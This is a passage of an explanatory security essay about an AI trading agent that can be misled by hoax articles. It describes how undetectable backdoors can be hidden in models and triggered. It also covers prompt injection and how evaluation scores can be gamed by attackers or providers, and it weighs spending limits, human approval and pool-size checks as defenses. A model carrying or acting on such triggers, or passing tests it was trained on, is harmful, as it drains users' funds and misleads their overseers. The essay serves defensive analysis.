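Rice's theorem doesn't even apply to a language model with a fixed maximum length for its inputs and outputs. Such a model always stops and has a finite number of possible inputs, so in principle someone could test them all. In practice there are far too many. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and prompts of 1,000 tokens, there are

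50,000¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁶⁹⁹

possible prompts. The number of atoms in the observable universe is usually put at around 10⁸⁰.

A guard contract can enforce a spending limit without anyone having to analyze the agent. Alice's wallet checks every request when it arrives and releases no more than 200 USDC a day. A guard contract can't enforce "never buy a worthless token" this way, because a token's worth depends on the world outside the program. Alice couldn't determine which articles are true even from a complete list of the model's outputs for all 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ prompts.

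### Backdoors that tests can't find

The model may also be compromised. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir show how a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor in a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories.

One of their methods works for any classifier and uses digital signatures. The trainer adds a component that checks whether part of the input is a valid signature on the rest. Almost no inputs pass this check, and the model behaves normally on those that fail. The trainer, who has the private key, can make small changes to an input so that it contains a valid signature, and the component then replaces the normal output with one the trainer has chosen. If nobody else can forge signatures, a tester who can only send inputs and read outputs has practically no chance of finding an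 input where the component changes the output. A tester who can inspect the weights might find the component.

Another method withstands inspection of the weights and training data, but Goldwasser and colleagues prove this only for some simple types of model, such as networks with one hidden layer of random weights. The trainer uses clean data and the normal training algorithm, and changes only the random numbers at the start, drawing them from a distribution with a secret pattern. To detect the pattern, a tester would have to solve a problem that researchers believe is computationally hard.

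Neither method shows that any language model in use has a backdoor, and the one that withstands inspection doesn't cover language models. The signature method is more relevant to Alice, because companies that keep their weights secret let outsiders only send inputs and read outputs. If her provider had built such a backdoor into its model, the provider could place a trigger in an article and make her agent buy the worthless token.

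A proof of inference would be valid for this purchase because the provider has committed to the backdoored weights, and those weights produce the swap from the article.

The provider could also prove that it trained the model correctly. This proof would expose an added signature check, but not a pattern in the random numbers used in training, because the training algorithm would still have run correctly. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the verifier could supply the random numbers, or that several servers, at least one of them honest, could generate them together.

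### Tighter limits

Louck and colleagues note that AP2's security documentation describes preventing prompt injection as infeasible and relies on limits to bound the damage. This approach partly works for Alice, because she can lose at most 1,400 USDC in seven days, however badly her agent trades.

What the agent may buy matters more than how much it may spend. Alice's original mandate allowed only ether, so under it the wallet would have blocked the purchase of the worthless token. The hoax might still have caused an ill-timed purchase of ether, but if the price then fell by 5%, she would have lost 9 USDC instead of 180. But the original mandate also prevented the agent from acting on news about other tokens, which is why she widened it. Patlan and colleagues describe the same tradeoff for ElizaOS, where removing the ability to send funds would make agents safer but much less useful.

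Per-user limits also don't cap what an attacker can earn in total. If 10,000 people use the same agent with the same limits and it reads the same article for all of them, the token's inventor could collect 1.8 million USDC without exceeding anyone's limit.

Limits also don't protect anyone if developers leave them out. Louck and colleagues found that AP2's sample agent for purchases with the user present creates mandates without constraints, and the software treats an empty list of constraints as having no violations. The lookup of payment methods happens before a mandate exists, so no limit in the mandate could have prevented that attack.

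### Approval by a person

Alice could require her own approval for any swap above 100 USDC. The wallet would have to enforce this, because an agent with a manipulated memory might not ask. The wallet should also apply the threshold to the day's total. Otherwise the agent could split the purchase into two swaps of 90 USDC.

Approval works only if people look at what they approve. Bucci and colleagues argue that when a system asks for confirmation of everything, people grant broad permissions to stop the interruptions. They give no data, but studies of older warnings support them. Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues, in *Android Permissions* (2012), found that only 17% of participants paid attention to an app's permissions when installing it. In their online survey, only 3% correctly answered all three questions about what permissions mean.

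*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analyzed more than 25 million browser warnings. Chrome users clicked through 70.2% of warnings about insecure connections. They dismissed the most common type of error faster and more often than others, which suggests that repetition reduces attention. But Firefox users clicked through only 33%, so people don't ignore every warning, and the design may affect whether they do.

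These studies are more than a decade old and don't involve payments by agents. Many of the browser warnings were probably false alarms, so clicking through them was often reasonable. Most of an agent's requests will be harmless too, which makes the comparison more worrying. If Alice has approved 200 good swaps, she has little reason to study the next one.

Even if she does, she may lack the information she needs. If her screen shows only the amount, the token and the agent's reason for buying it, the hoax that misled the agent may mislead her too. The signers at Bybit had a similar problem, because their screen misrepresented the transaction they approved. Alice would be better off with facts from sources other than the agent and the article, such as that the token's pool contains only 100 USDC and that one account can withdraw all of it.

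A smart contract can also read the pool's size. Alice's wallet could refuse any pool with less than, say, 100,000 USDC, which would have blocked this swap without asking her. The inventor would then need far more money to set up the trap. Rules like this also leave her fewer requests to approve, so she can give more attention to the rest.

### Certified evaluation scores

A provider could also publish proven test scores for its model's trading decisions. Suppose the model makes no bad purchase in 1,000 tests. If its true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with it at 95% confidence satisfies

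(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

The perfect score is therefore consistent with a failure rate of up to about 0.3%. With 10,000 customers and one decision a day for each, that could mean 30 bad purchases a day. To lower that bound to one in a million, the provider would need about 3 million tests without a failure. At zkAgent's speed for GPT-2, with 512 tokens per test, proving 1,000 tests would take about 57 hours, and proving 3 million on the same hardware would take more than 19 years.

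The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and that real articles resemble the test articles. An attacker breaks the second assumption by choosing the article. Suppose each new wording of a hoax has a 0.3% chance of fooling the model. An attacker who tries 1,000 wordings will find at least one that works with a probability of

1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The attacker can then use that wording against every customer. A backdoor is even worse, because a model with one could pass all 3 million tests and still fail every time its trainer uses the trigger.

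The provider can break the assumptions too. If it writes ten test articles and makes 100 slight variations of each, Alice learns little more than she would from ten tests. If it knows the questions beforehand, it can train the model on them. An independent party should therefore select the tests at random after the provider has committed to the weights.

The program that grades the answers also has to be correct, because a proof shows only that the program counted no failures. Louck and colleagues couldn't grade their attack with false claims by searching the agent's answer for the promoted product's name, because an agent may also name a product it rejects. They wrote a more elaborate program and checked its results by hand. Trades are even harder to grade, because profit or loss doesn't reliably show whether a purchase was sensible.

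Red-team tests are more realistic because the testers search for failures as an attacker would. Any failure they find shows that the model can fail, but if they find none, the 0.3% bound doesn't apply because they didn't draw their attempts at random. The next attacker may also have a better idea or more time.
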